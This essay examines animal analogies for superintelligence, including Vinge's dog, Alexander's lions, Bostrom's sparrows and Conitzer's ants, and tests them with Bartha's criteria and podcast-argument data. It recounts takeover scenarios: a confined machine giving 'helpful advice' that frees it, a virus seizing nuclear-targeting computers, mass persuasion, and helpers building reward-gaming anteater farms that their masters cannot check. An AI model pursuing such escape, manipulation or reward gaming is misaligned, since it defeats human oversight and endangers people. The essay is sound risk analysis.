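# Animal analogies for superintelligence: what the wolf and the gun can and cannot predict

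## Vinge's dog, Alexander's lions, and the wolf and the gun

A species analogy is an argument that compares humans facing a superintelligence to an animal facing humans. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who warn about superintelligence have used dogs, lions, goldfish, cats and ants in these analogies, and one of the plainest examples is a wolf that meets a man with a gun.

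A wolf can judge teeth, speed and numbers, which settle fights between wolves. A lone man does badly on all three, so he looks like prey to the wolf, but he can kill it with a gun from two hundred metres away.

A gun is a different kind of weapon from a wolf's teeth. Somebody had to find and smelt the ore for its barrel. Its powder works because certain substances, mixed in the right proportions, burn without any air from outside. The hunter bought the finished gun and powder from people he had never met. A wolf has no concept of smelting, chemical reactions or purchases, so it could not have predicted the gun by watching the man. Surviving the first shot would not help it much, because although it may well learn to keep away from men after hearing the bang, it still would not know what had happened, and nobody could tell it.

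The gun is *unforeseeable* for the wolf, because the wolf does not predict it beforehand, and *incomprehensible*, because the wolf does not understand it afterwards, even with an explanation. Very often a mind fails to foresee something but can understand it later. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who coined the phrase "technological singularity", illustrated the difference in an interview with Wired, reprinted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). He imagined bringing Mark Twain to the twenty-first century by time machine. Twain could hardly have predicted what he would find, but Vinge expected him to catch up in a day or two. A goldfish on the same tour would not catch up, because no explanation of the modern world could mean to it what it means to people.

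Prediction without understanding is common too. A dog that sees its owner pick up the car keys predicts the drive but understands nothing about the car. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats prediction and understanding separately in his papers on the limits of AI control. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, but adds that better-than-random statistical prediction may still be possible. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people would in practice fail to comprehend some of the explanations a superintelligence gave them.

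Whether people expect a machine's methods to be merely unforeseeable or incomprehensible matters in practice. If the methods are merely unforeseeable, people can study the first surprise, ask for an explanation and prepare for the next one. If they are incomprehensible, people will learn about as much from the first surprise as the wolf learns from the bang, which is something about when to run but nothing about how guns work.

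The argument uses animals because humans cannot give direct examples of options that humans could not have imagined, as Conitzer points out in a chapter about ants that try to align humans with their interests. It starts from a case in which humans are the more intelligent party, the *source* (wolf and human), and uses it to draw conclusions about a case in which they would be the less intelligent one, the *target* (human and machine). Source and target are supposed to share an *intelligence gap*, a difference in cognitive ability between two parties, whatever its cause.

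People can draw either a *general conclusion* or a *detailed scenario* from an analogy. A general conclusion, such as "Expect means you did not think of", describes the kind of outcome without naming a method, date or sequence. A detailed scenario, such as "The machine will first copy itself onto every computer, then seize the missiles, then bargain", names particular methods and events in order. A wolf could in principle be right about a general conclusion, but it lacks the concepts it would need for a detailed scenario.

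Whether a species analogy is useful depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Wilks (2019) quotes in a Gresham College lecture, requires intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general cognitive domains. That excludes chess programs and leaves open how much power such an intellect would have. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". MIRI's definition already includes the advantage that the gun represents, so a species analogy is useful only under a definition like Bostrom's, which leaves open whether better thinking leads to that advantage.

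### Vinge's essay of 1993

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge uses animals at almost every step of the argument, each time for a different purpose.

Vinge begins with pace, writing that animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work. A population tests a variation by living or dying with it, so the world serves as its own simulator. Humans can run the test in their heads, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. That last step is weaker than it looks, because the move from selection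 to foresight replaced one mechanism with another, while faster machines would only speed up the existing one. A few pages later, Vinge himself treats speed alone as the lesser kind of superiority.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge replied that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits, robins or chimpanzees can use people as theirs. This conclusion is purely general, and it overlooks the fact that people would design the machine, whereas no rabbit ever designed a human. Good's proviso was about design, so the comparison with rabbits has no bearing on it. Vinge later half concedes the point, writing that people are the initiators and have the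 freedom to establish initial conditions, though he compares this to starting an avalanche.

He then reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, who write specific stories about technology, had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. He also asks what happens a month or two after superhuman machines arrive, or a day or two, and admits that he has only analogies to offer. He names one, the rise of humankind. The writers' difficulty is some evidence that the future is unforeseeable, but it has little bearing on whether people would understand that future once it came, because a novelist who cannot invent a machine's plan might still be able to follow it on reading it.

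Vinge introduced the dog in an argument about confining superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being the machine, shut in a house with limited data access to the outside and masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, five of your years take less than three minutes of theirs. Vinge used the term *weak superhumanity* for a human-like mind that runs much faster. Such a mind would constantly surprise its keepers, but a keeper who later read the record could, given enough years, follow each step and understand most of what it did.

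*Strong superhumanity* is Vinge's term for a mind that is better in kind and not only faster. He found it hard to say precisely what that would be like, and offered a comparison in place of a description:

> Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?

At the million-fold rate, the thousand years would pass in about nine hours, and Vinge clearly expects that the dog would gain experience but still have a dog's mind. In the symposium paper, he adds in brackets that a dog mind cleverly rewired *before* the speed-up might show something different. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the other version of the essay, omits this aside. That is a pity, because the aside attributes the dog's shortfall to how its mind is built rather than to how long it has had to think.

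Vinge's dog is a thought experiment whose result he leaves as a question, but it supports fairly well the modest conclusion that extra time does not close every intelligence gap. It does not support the further claim that something could stand above humans as humans stand above dogs. A reader can accept the dog example and still hold that improving on the human mind takes only more speed, memory and patience, with no rewiring. Vinge assumes otherwise but gives no real argument, only the remark that the difference "appears to be profound".

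Bostrom later drew a similar distinction. In Wilks's summary, he separates superintelligences by speed, collectivity and quality. Speed corresponds roughly to Vinge's weak form, and quality to the strong form. Wilks agrees that speed cannot be enough, because very fast calculators have existed for decades. This is a weaker argument than Vinge's dog, since a calculator is narrow as well as fast, while a dog has a general but limited mind.

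Vinge returns to animals when he asks how bad things could get. He lists the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility, then tells the reader to think of the different ways people relate to animals, and imagines minds of roughly human level working as components of larger ones. People keep dogs, farm cattle and ignore most beetles, so the comparison widens the range of possible outcomes without indicating which of these treatments humans would get.

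From all this Vinge inferred that change would accelerate enormously, that the new minds would not be tools for people to use, and that the era after their arrival would be deeply strange. He left open whether such minds would arrive at all and what strongly superhuman ones would do. He discussed Roger Penrose's and John Searle's objections to machine minds, and the conjecture that a single neuron computes far more than most researchers believed. His most precise forecast was that he would be surprised if the new minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based it largely on the trend in computer hardware, and not at all on the animal comparisons.

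### What Vinge changed later

In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, Vinge called the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom the closest analogy, and said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) made both claims more cautiously. He called the rise of humankind "perhaps" the closest analogy, listed it alongside fire, agriculture, the printing press and the beginnings of life, and described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

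If the future beyond that point were "completely" unknowable, general conclusions would be as worthless as detailed scenarios, and Vinge could not claim that humans would lose control. His warning makes sense only with the weaker word, "less", but he did not settle on it. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he sided more strongly than most people with those who think nobody can see past the event, and he again used the example of a goldfish, which could not understand what the two men were doing.

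Vinge's 2005 talk also distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than a hundred hours and come without obvious precursors. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. The animal comparison does not help to choose between the two, since he cited "the closest analogies" only as grounds for being nervous about changes of this size.

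In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) went further and changed the analogy. He wrote that the rise of humans was certainly unknowable to humanity's animal precursors and was still the most recent parallel. But he had come to think that what was happening might be more like the Cambrian Explosion, the comparatively sudden appearance of a great variety of complex life forms about half a billion years ago. His reason was that several routes to superhuman minds were advancing at once (AI, the amplification of human intelligence, computer networks together with their users, and a fine mesh of tiny networked devices), and he asked what would follow if most of them succeeded.

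The new source changes the picture of who would be there after the singularity. The rise of humans put a single species on top, whereas the Cambrian analogy has many kinds of mind appearing together, which raises the question of whether the first movers will block the rest. Vinge even suggested that the new minds should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. His general conclusion did not change, however. Asked whether people knew more about the world after the singularity than they had in 1993, he thought not, because the intelligence of the top players would be beyond them. He was more hopeful about the run-up, which he called a more tractable question.

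In the 2012 interview, Vinge also passed on an objection from a friend in robotics, who accepted everything except the claim that the new world would be unintelligible. The friend said it would be intelligible to someone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, and he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who had amplified their own minds would understand what "the likes of you and me" would not. The wolf analogy leaves out this possibility, because wolves never had the option of amplifying their own intelligence to understand guns.

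### Alexander's lions

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote his *Superintelligence FAQ* in 2016 as an introduction for lay readers. He uses lions to answer the question of why a hostile AI, as a program on a computer, should have any chance against humanity. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, he replies, and intelligence is the only advantage people have over them, yet people keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and hold them on the brink of extinction. A tiger's advantage over a lion is one of degree, but humans, he writes, are playing a different game altogether, one that no lion will ever be able to comprehend.

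He then raises the obvious objection himself, that a single human among lions, with no raw materials for building technology, is "going to get ripped to shreds". He answers that a lone superintelligence would be better placed because it could manipulate the human civilization around it. Humans do need civilization and its accumulated tools to dominate lions, so the answer is reasonable, but it makes the case for the superintelligence rest partly on its access to people and their networks and less on the size of the intelligence gap.

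Alexander's best-known use of the lions comes in a parenthesis. He speculates that a superintelligence might find a pattern of buzzes and hums that makes any listener hypnotizable. He admits that this sounds silly to him, but says nuclear weapons would probably have sounded silly to lions speculating about what humans might accomplish. He concludes that we should "expect the unexpected".

This is an effective reply to the complaint "that sounds silly". If a lion's sense of the absurd would have misled it about nuclear weapons, then a human's sense of the absurd is poor evidence against a superintelligence's methods. But the analogy doesn't make the hums more likely. Lions could imagine any number of silly human weapons, such as claws as long as a tree or a roar that stops the heart, and nearly all of their guesses would be wrong. Nuclear weapons stand out from these guesses only because Alexander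 already knew that humans had built them. He seems to see this, since he offers the hums as an outlandish possibility and draws only the general moral.

The passage also mixes up the two failures. A lion that finds nuclear weapons silly understands the suggestion well enough to reject it, so the weapons are unforeseeable for that lion, which is roughly in Twain's position. The lions in the earlier passage could never comprehend the human game. Real lions are like them, and could not form any view of nuclear weapons.

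Alexander drops the lion analogy when he gives specific examples of what a superintelligence might do. It might spread a virus through the world's computers until it controlled the ones that target nuclear weapons, or it might persuade people to side with it. To make these examples plausible, he cites Hitler's oratory and the fortune of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Both are cases of humans using human methods, so they can lend support to a method that a human could think of. He returns to the lions when he discusses whether careful researchers could lock a superintelligence away. People who try to judge that, he writes, are like lions trying to work out whether nuclear weapons are something humans can do. He does not treat this as decisive. He also argues that even if a secure enough prison existed, a machine inside it would be useless, because accepting a cure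 for cancer from it would itself breach security.

### Where the wolf and the gun comes from

The wolf and the gun has no known author. It is an illustration, and several writers have come close to it from different directions.

*The Power of Intelligence*, a MIRI essay by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, contains most of the elements of the analogy. Five million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of lions ruled the day and the ancestors of wolves roamed the night. Then came the "Squishy Things", which had no armour, claws or venom. They had no metal or mines, and their soft fingers could not break a tree. An imaginary onlooker concludes that they are clearly not dangerous, reasoning that they would need steel to cut stone and cannot excrete it.

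The essay does mention guns, but for other purposes. It lists machine guns and rifles among the things that the Squishy Things lacked in the beginning. Later Yudkowsky complains that people say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". He argues that weighing intelligence against guns makes no sense, because intelligence produced the guns. No wolf faces a gun in the essay, and the question of what a weaker mind could grasp hardly arises, because the onlooker is not an animal. The onlooker knows about DNA and Planck intervals but reasons badly about what it knows, a failure of foresight that a better argument could have corrected.

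Kesteloot's *AGI Analogies* (2018) is closer in structure to the wolf and the gun. Two cats agree to sit still whatever happens, and a person with a laser pointer immediately gets them to break the agreement. No cat would think of developing a laser, and the cats don't even recognize the moving dot as an attack, whereas a wolf under fire at least knows that something is wrong. Kesteloot asks readers to imagine that something would happen and leave them helpless, but says that imagining the specific approach is "by definition impossible".

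Wolves and guns meet in *The Wolf's Preyer*, an undated parable. A pack of wolves, tired of the limits of its forests, decides to create a beast more cunning than itself. The wolves talk only about what this "Maker" will provide and never about what it might demand. The Makers supply meat for a time, but later they grow tired of feeding wolves and come back with guns and flying machines to kill most of them. The story doesn't address what the wolves could have understood about the guns. But these wolves made the hunter themselves, an element missing from Vinge's analogy with rabbits.

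## The claims that animal analogies are used to support

People use the best-known animal analogies to support at least four claims about the weaker party: that it cannot resist the stronger party, should not create it, cannot understand it, and cannot give it sensible instructions. These claims are separate, but people often shift between them. Someone can accept that humans would fail to understand a superintelligence and still doubt that it would defeat them, or expect humans to lose but to understand perfectly well how they lost.

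### Gorillas, sparrows and a staircase

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas to argue that the weaker party cannot resist. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are physically far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The comparison doesn't require the stronger party to hate the weaker one, since people who clear a forest for timber or farmland may have nothing against the gorillas in it.

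Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes the same point with a farm animal. He tells people who want to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species to ask a chicken. Gorillas are endangered, while people breed chickens by the billion, so the two cases have little in common except that humans decide what happens to the animal. Together they support the conclusion that the more intelligent party would be in charge but, like Vinge's remark about the different ways people relate to animals, they don't show how the weaker party would fare.

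Bostrom uses a fable about sparrows to illustrate the claim that a weaker party should not create a stronger one before learning how to control it. In the fable, which opens his 2014 book, a flock of sparrows tired of building nests decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to build nests for them, look after the old and the young, and watch the neighbourhood cat. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. The others think finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. Scronkfinkle and a few others stay behind to work on taming, but they have no owl to practise on, and Bostrom does not say how the story ends.

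Bostrom's fable of the sparrows who plan to raise an owl illustrates a problem of timing. The sparrows have no owl to practise taming until the egg hatches, and by then it may be too late to learn. The fable has hardly anything to do with an intelligence gap. Owls are dangerous to sparrows because they have talons, and these sparrows, who hold meetings and make plans, seem at least as clever as any owl. AI researchers are somewhat better off than the sparrows because they can practise on today's weaker systems, but they can't be sure that what works on those would work on a superintelligence.

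The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar warning using chimpanzees. Their fate now depends on humans, so they would have had good reason to be cautious if they had ever had a say in whether humans should exist. Carlsmith also notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because people shape the AI systems they build, an influence chimpanzees did not have over human evolution. He has also suggested that a better analogy for AI would be an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it is out. A virus has no intelligence, so people can lose control of something without being less intelligent than it.

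Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, uses the analogy mainly to make a point about understanding. In 2015 he drew intelligence as a staircase, with ants near the bottom and chickens, apes and humans on higher steps. A chimpanzee can get used to seeing a skyscraper, but in Urban's view it will never grasp that people built it. He then places a machine slightly above humans and asks readers to suppose that the gap is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees. He says a machine on a much higher step could spend years trying to teach people the simplest part of what it knows without succeeding.

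Urban's drawing makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. Like Vinge in his dog example, he assumes that the scale continues above humans in the same way, but drawing a higher step doesn't show that a mind could exist at that level.

### Conitzer's ants

A superintelligence might be willing to obey people who don't know what to ask of it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks whether people could give an AI good instructions, leaving aside whether anyone could build one that follows them.

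He expects that a superintelligence would have options that humans could not have imagined and that human concepts hardly fit. He can't give an example, because any option a writer can describe is one that a human has imagined. Alexander's hypnotic hums fail as an example for this reason. Inventions that would have astonished people in the past don't help much either, since somebody could have explained most of them to those people. The lack of an example doesn't show that there are no such options, since people can be confident that there are good jokes nobody has thought of, even though they can't tell one.

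Conitzer therefore puts ants in the place of humans and humans in the place of AI, and supposes that the ants have somehow got the humans to serve them. He asks what would happen if humans did what the ants wanted *by the ants' own concepts*, rather than what a kindly human would do for them, because people usually think of aligning AI as getting it to do what they themselves consider important. He answers with seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, but they never study the world, so they are helpless when the ants start dying of a disease.

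In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms. They drop each anteater next to a colony, where they can enjoy killing it at once, but sometimes it eats many ants first. This is worse by the ants' own standards than having no humans at all, yet they cannot object because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about badly instructed machines, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, in which the reader can see that people should have known better. With a real superintelligence, he thinks, people might "never know, or even be able to know, what hit us".

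The ants can neither foresee nor understand the anteater farm, but a human reader understands it immediately. Anyone who has thought about paying a bounty for dead rats can foresee that somebody will start breeding rats. The memoir cannot show people a failure that people could not understand, for the same reason that Conitzer could not give a direct example. But it does show that less intelligent beings can be unable to see a pattern that more intelligent ones find simple.

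The fifth memoir describes the obvious remedy, which is to forbid actions that the ants would not recognize. When a fungus breaks out, the humans identify it. They may lead infected ants away from the colony, which an ant can recognize, but they may not develop an antifungal treatment, because that is too far beyond an ant's understanding. Many colonies collapse. The fourth memoir covers another popular proposal, an AI that only answers questions. Its humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants again die of the fungus.

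The seventh memoir is by an engineer of spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has studied what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It has concluded that they would want some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop at accelerated speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than theirs.

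The memoirs present a dilemma. If the helpers may use only methods that their masters understand, they can't give most of the help they are capable of. But if they may use any method, the masters can't check what they are doing and may end up surrounded by anteater farms. This dilemma arises wherever one party gives the orders and the other has useful options that the first has no concepts for, so it doesn't depend much on the biology of ants.

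But humans, unlike ants, can make rules about methods they have never thought of. A human can say "use any method you like, but don't kill us, and don't do anything that we couldn't undo". Conitzer comes close to this case in his sixth memoir, in which the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars and many other planets with laboratories that work on ant safety, while the ants stay on Earth and live much as before. Conitzer worries about a universe devoted to one species on one planet, and about opportunities the ants might have wanted if they had known of them. This failure is far milder than the death of the colony, and Conitzer grants that some people might find the arrangement acceptable.

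Conitzer concedes that the cases differ in several ways, including that ants could never bring such a situation about, and that ants and humans both evolved, while people make AI. He replies that he only wants to know what the aligned state would look like, so it doesn't matter how anyone reached it. This is mostly fair, but the helper's origin also affects that state. An AI that has learned from human writing starts with many human concepts, whereas humans have to work out from the outside what matters to an ant. Conitzer also assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, with "no cyborgs and no biohacking", which rules out the escape that Vinge's friend in robotics had in mind.

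Conitzer also asks whether most alignment researchers have an ant-sized gap in mind, and describes several lesser kinds of AI that they might mean. One understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could, or almost could, understand a single subject after a lifetime of study. People could still follow its reasoning with enough effort and help, and could usefully take part in decisions. He doubts that progress would stop there, because humans appeared so recently and are unlikely to be near a limit.

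He finds a second possibility more realistic, in which an AI is vastly better than people in only a few respects. It might, for instance, rapidly deploy an organism that kills everyone, yet be unable to develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Humans would then die without facing a superintelligence, and perhaps without facing anything they could not understand. The claim that the weaker party cannot resist can therefore be true even if that party understands what it faces.

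### Testing the wolf and the gun

In an argument from analogy, the source has certain features, P, and an outcome, Q. The target also has P, so it will probably have Q as well. For example, if a drug damages the livers of mice, and people break it down in the same way, it will probably damage human livers too. The shared way of breaking down the drug matters because it is connected to the damage, unlike a similarity such as hair color.

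The philosopher Paul Bartha bases his test of such arguments on this difference. He asks whether there is a known link from P to Q in the source, such as a causal one, and whether the same link could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. An argument that passes is plausible enough to take seriously, but passing doesn't establish how probable the conclusion is. Similarities with no link to the outcome add no support, however many there are.

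The analogy of the wolf and the gun has several features. Some explain why the wolf is surprised, others why it never understands, and others why it dies, so Bartha's test has to be applied to each feature separately.

| Feature of the source | What it helps to explain | Does it hold in the target? |
|---|---|---|
| The man has concepts that the wolf lacks, such as smelting and chemical reactions | The wolf does not foresee the gun | Yes, if the machine is better in kind; a machine that is only faster could still surprise people, but they could understand its methods later |
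| The man has tools and knowledge from many other people | He owns a gun that he could not have invented | Partly; a machine can learn from human records, but humans have those records too |
| The wolf has no language | Nobody can explain the gun to it | No; people can ask for explanations, though they may not follow all of them |
| The man wants the wolf dead | He fires | Unknown; this depends on the machine's goals |
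| The man can get within range and pull a trigger | His knowledge has a physical effect | Unknown; this depends on what people connect the machine to and whom it can persuade |
| Wolves did not make the man | They had no chance to make him harmless | No; people design, train and test the machine |

The first feature passes both parts of the test fairly well. The link in the source is clear, since a wolf that cannot think of burning powder cannot think of a weapon that uses it. The link could hold in the target too, if a superintelligence can think of things that people can't, or at least won't in time. The argument for surprise requires little else beyond the assumption that the machine will act on some of those ideas.

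The third feature is a problem for the argument about understanding. A wolf doesn't understand the gun because it lacks the necessary concepts and has no language in which somebody could teach it new ones. Humans do have language, and perhaps they could use it to learn concepts they lack. People might still fail to understand a superintelligence, but the wolf's case can't show that they would, because a wolf wouldn't understand the gun even if the gun were easy to explain.

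An argument that humans will be killed needs further premises. The machine must have an effective means of killing, physical access to the world, and a goal that human deaths would serve, or at least one it pursues without regard for humans. Its makers' precautions must fail, and people must fail to stop it in time. In the story of the wolf and the gun, all of these conditions are met from the start, because an armed man who wants to shoot a wolf is already within range. Readers who apply the story to machines easily carry over the man's motive and clear line of fire, though neither follows from an intelligence gap.

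Some invented numbers show how much the extra conditions could matter. Suppose that each condition has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that both conditions for surprise hold (the machine has ideas that people lack, and it acts on one of them) is then 0.8², or 0.64. The probability that all five conditions for killing hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. This calculation is easy to misuse because it covers only one route to killing, and there may be several. A machine could kill people as a side effect, much as builders kill frogs when they drain a marsh, and if many such machines exist, only one of them has to go wrong. Surprise is also not necessarily more probable than death, because people could die by a method that they had predicted in detail. The wolf's case shows that the *analogy* supports surprise better than it supports death, because surprise depends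 on fewer features that the machine may lack.

The last row of the table shows the difference that Carlsmith noted for chimpanzees, which is probably the most important one. Neither wolves nor chimpanzees could select humans for gentleness, examine their brains or refuse to let them have guns. AI developers can do roughly equivalent things to their systems. Whether this breaks the analogy depends on how well they can do them. If training reliably produces the character that developers want, the fate of the wolf is weak evidence about the fate of humans. If training produces systems whose goals nobody can check, developers have helped make the stronger party but have gained little control over it. An argument about this has to look at how training works, and the animal cases provide no evidence about that.

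### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Some critics think that people who worry about AI should largely stop arguing from analogies. They say a vivid comparison gives listeners the impression that a credible model of future AI behavior exists when none does, even if the speaker meant it only as an illustration. They also object to how people choose their comparisons. In an interview, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated an analogy she had heard on an art podcast, in which training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be cute and charming but is fundamentally alien and could tear off your face when it grows up. The critics ask why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever.

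If Cotra only wanted to show that a well-raised creature *could* turn dangerous, the chimpanzee is enough, because a single case proves a possibility. To show that AI is *likely* to turn out this way, she would need a reason to think that AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog. The critics find the same selectiveness in arguments about whether training gives an AI the goals that its developers intended. People who doubt this often compare training to human evolution, which favoured having many descendants but produced people who want other things. They could also have compared it to how a person learns within a single lifetime.

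A golden retriever is friendly largely because people selected its ancestors for friendliness over many generations. A hand-raised chimpanzee has had a human upbringing, but its ancestors bred without human help. The dog is the better analogy for AI in this respect, because developers alter a system's makeup much more directly than any chimpanzee keeper can. But dogs and chimpanzees are both less intelligent than the people who raise them, so the success of dog breeding doesn't show that people could make something more intelligent than themselves friendly.

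The critics distinguish three uses of analogy. An analogy can explain an unfamiliar concept, put a picture in somebody's head, or serve as an example from a *reference class*, a set of comparable past cases used to estimate how often something happens. Only the third use provides evidence, and the critics think even this evidence is weak until somebody has looked for all the relevant cases, not only those that fit the desired conclusion. Urban's staircase explains a concept, Bostrom's fable gives readers a picture, and Hinton's chicken would be evidence only as one entry in a long list of species.

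Humans shaped the fates of gorillas, chickens, wolves and golden retrievers alike, so even a list of a hundred species would cover only one case of greater intelligence. Humans also have particular appetites and fears that a machine might not share.

Defenders of analogies reply that the critics have nothing better to offer. The critics extrapolate from current trends, and expect AI systems to develop within human society, learn from human data and share many human concepts. Defenders object that the critics have no detailed model to support this expectation, and that calling it a straightforward extrapolation hides an intuition about which trends will continue. One defender calls this reasoning by analogy with extra steps. An explicit analogy at least lets everyone see the argument and say where the comparison fails. The reply convincingly shows that the critics' own picture needs support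 too, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee a more representative example.

Other defenders point out that most people need something concrete to picture, and that a writer who gives up analogies will lose the argument to one who doesn't. They suggest that writers present a rival analogy alongside their own and explain where they think AI falls between the two. Cotra's interviewer did raise a rival, that AI is a tool like Google Maps. The critics answered that most intelligent optimists about AI don't think of it that way, so the comparison misrepresented the other side. Comparing AI to a golden retriever would have challenged the chimpanzee analogy more, and pairing analogies is only useful if writers choose rivals of that sort.

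### How often people argue from the intelligence gap

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) provide some figures that bear on how many warnings about AI rely on animal analogies. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews in which many prominent researchers and executives have talked about AI. For the first version of the study, published in December 2025, they collected 463 transcripts and used three language models to find the arguments in them. Two models independently summarized what each guest said about AI and broke it down into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their results and chose or combined them. The models also labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value judgement, and noted whether the guest had stated it or left it unsaid.

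A revised version from September 2026 covers 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic. Truong and colleagues group the arguments behind them by "mechanism", the series of causal steps that leads to the conclusion. In one mechanism, which is almost exactly the gorilla problem, AI surpasses human intelligence, and because a far more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. This mechanism occurs in 6 arguments by 4 speakers. In another, which is closer to the wolf's confusion, an AI's thinking or methods could lie outside human imagination, so people fail to recognize or predict what it does. It occurs in 5 arguments, also by 4 speakers.

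The pessimistic mechanisms in the revised study cover 115 arguments. The intelligence gap accounts for about 5 per cent of them, and the two mechanisms together for just under 10 per cent. The most common mechanism, with 14 arguments by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence has goals that conflict with human survival. The next, with 11 arguments, is that technology in general is outrunning human wisdom. Most of these pessimists, then, do not infer disaster from the intelligence gap alone. They add a claim about what the machine would want or how fast technology is moving, and the analogy of the wolf and the gun includes neither.

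The figures measure mechanisms, though, not animal stories. If a guest mentioned gorillas in an argument about goals, the study would count it under goals. Yampolskiy's argument in the first version has more than thirty premises. One is that survivors might live under the control of superintelligent systems like animals in a zoo, but most of the others concern the failure of safety measures, and the argument would hardly change without the zoo. The guests are also not a random sample of people who worry about AI, and with only four speakers behind each mechanism, one more talkative guest could change the ranking. Language models did most of the sorting, and although they agreed with one another fairly often, they could have made the same mistakes.

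The first version also reports that nearly 96 per cent of the arguments about AI left at least one premise unsaid. Speakers stated almost all of the factual premises but left out about half of the causal ones. The first question in Bartha's test is about the link from P to Q, which in these arguments is usually a causal premise. So a listener who hears that AI will be far more intelligent than people, and that this will end badly, often has to supply the link. An animal story makes that easy, because everybody already knows how being cleverer lets the man with the gun win.

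Disagreements often start from these causal premises. Truong and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest point where each pair conflicted. In the revised version, that point was a causal claim in about 40 per cent of cases, although only about 29 per cent of the premises were causal claims. One pair in the first version sets Yampolskiy against Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who rejects scenarios of sudden extinction. Truong and colleagues trace their disagreement to whether people can control an AI's behaviour through design. LeCun thinks they can, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Carlsmith noted the same difference between the makers of AI and the chimpanzees, and neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy could settle the question with a better animal analogy.

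Optimists on the podcast use the disanalogies too. In six arguments, five speakers claim that the human drive to dominate came from natural selection, and that a designed machine would have no such drive unless somebody gave it one. The study found the same number of arguments for the intelligence gap. One speaker starts from an enormous gap and reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that beings with such different capabilities would have different interests, so a superintelligence would have no reason to fight over anything that humans care about. People ignore most beetles for roughly this reason, but they still destroy beetles' habitat when they want to build on it.

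## Theory: what a weaker mind can predict about a stronger one

A weaker mind can often predict how a contest with a stronger one will end without predicting the moves. A chess novice can be nearly certain of losing to Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, without knowing where he will move his knight. The warning "expect means you did not think of" is the same kind of prediction, and people can defend it without the wolf analogy.

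### Vingean uncertainty

The name for this state of mind comes from *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. Under Vingean uncertainty, people become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about the outcome of those actions. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. Its programmers couldn't know its moves in advance, but they still knew that it would try to win. The article adds that this contradicts the claim that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

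The gain in confidence is harder to identify. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a weak chess player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move, and then that of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". In both cases the player can only guess the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess twice. It is then unclear what his belief that Kasparov is the better player lets him predict.

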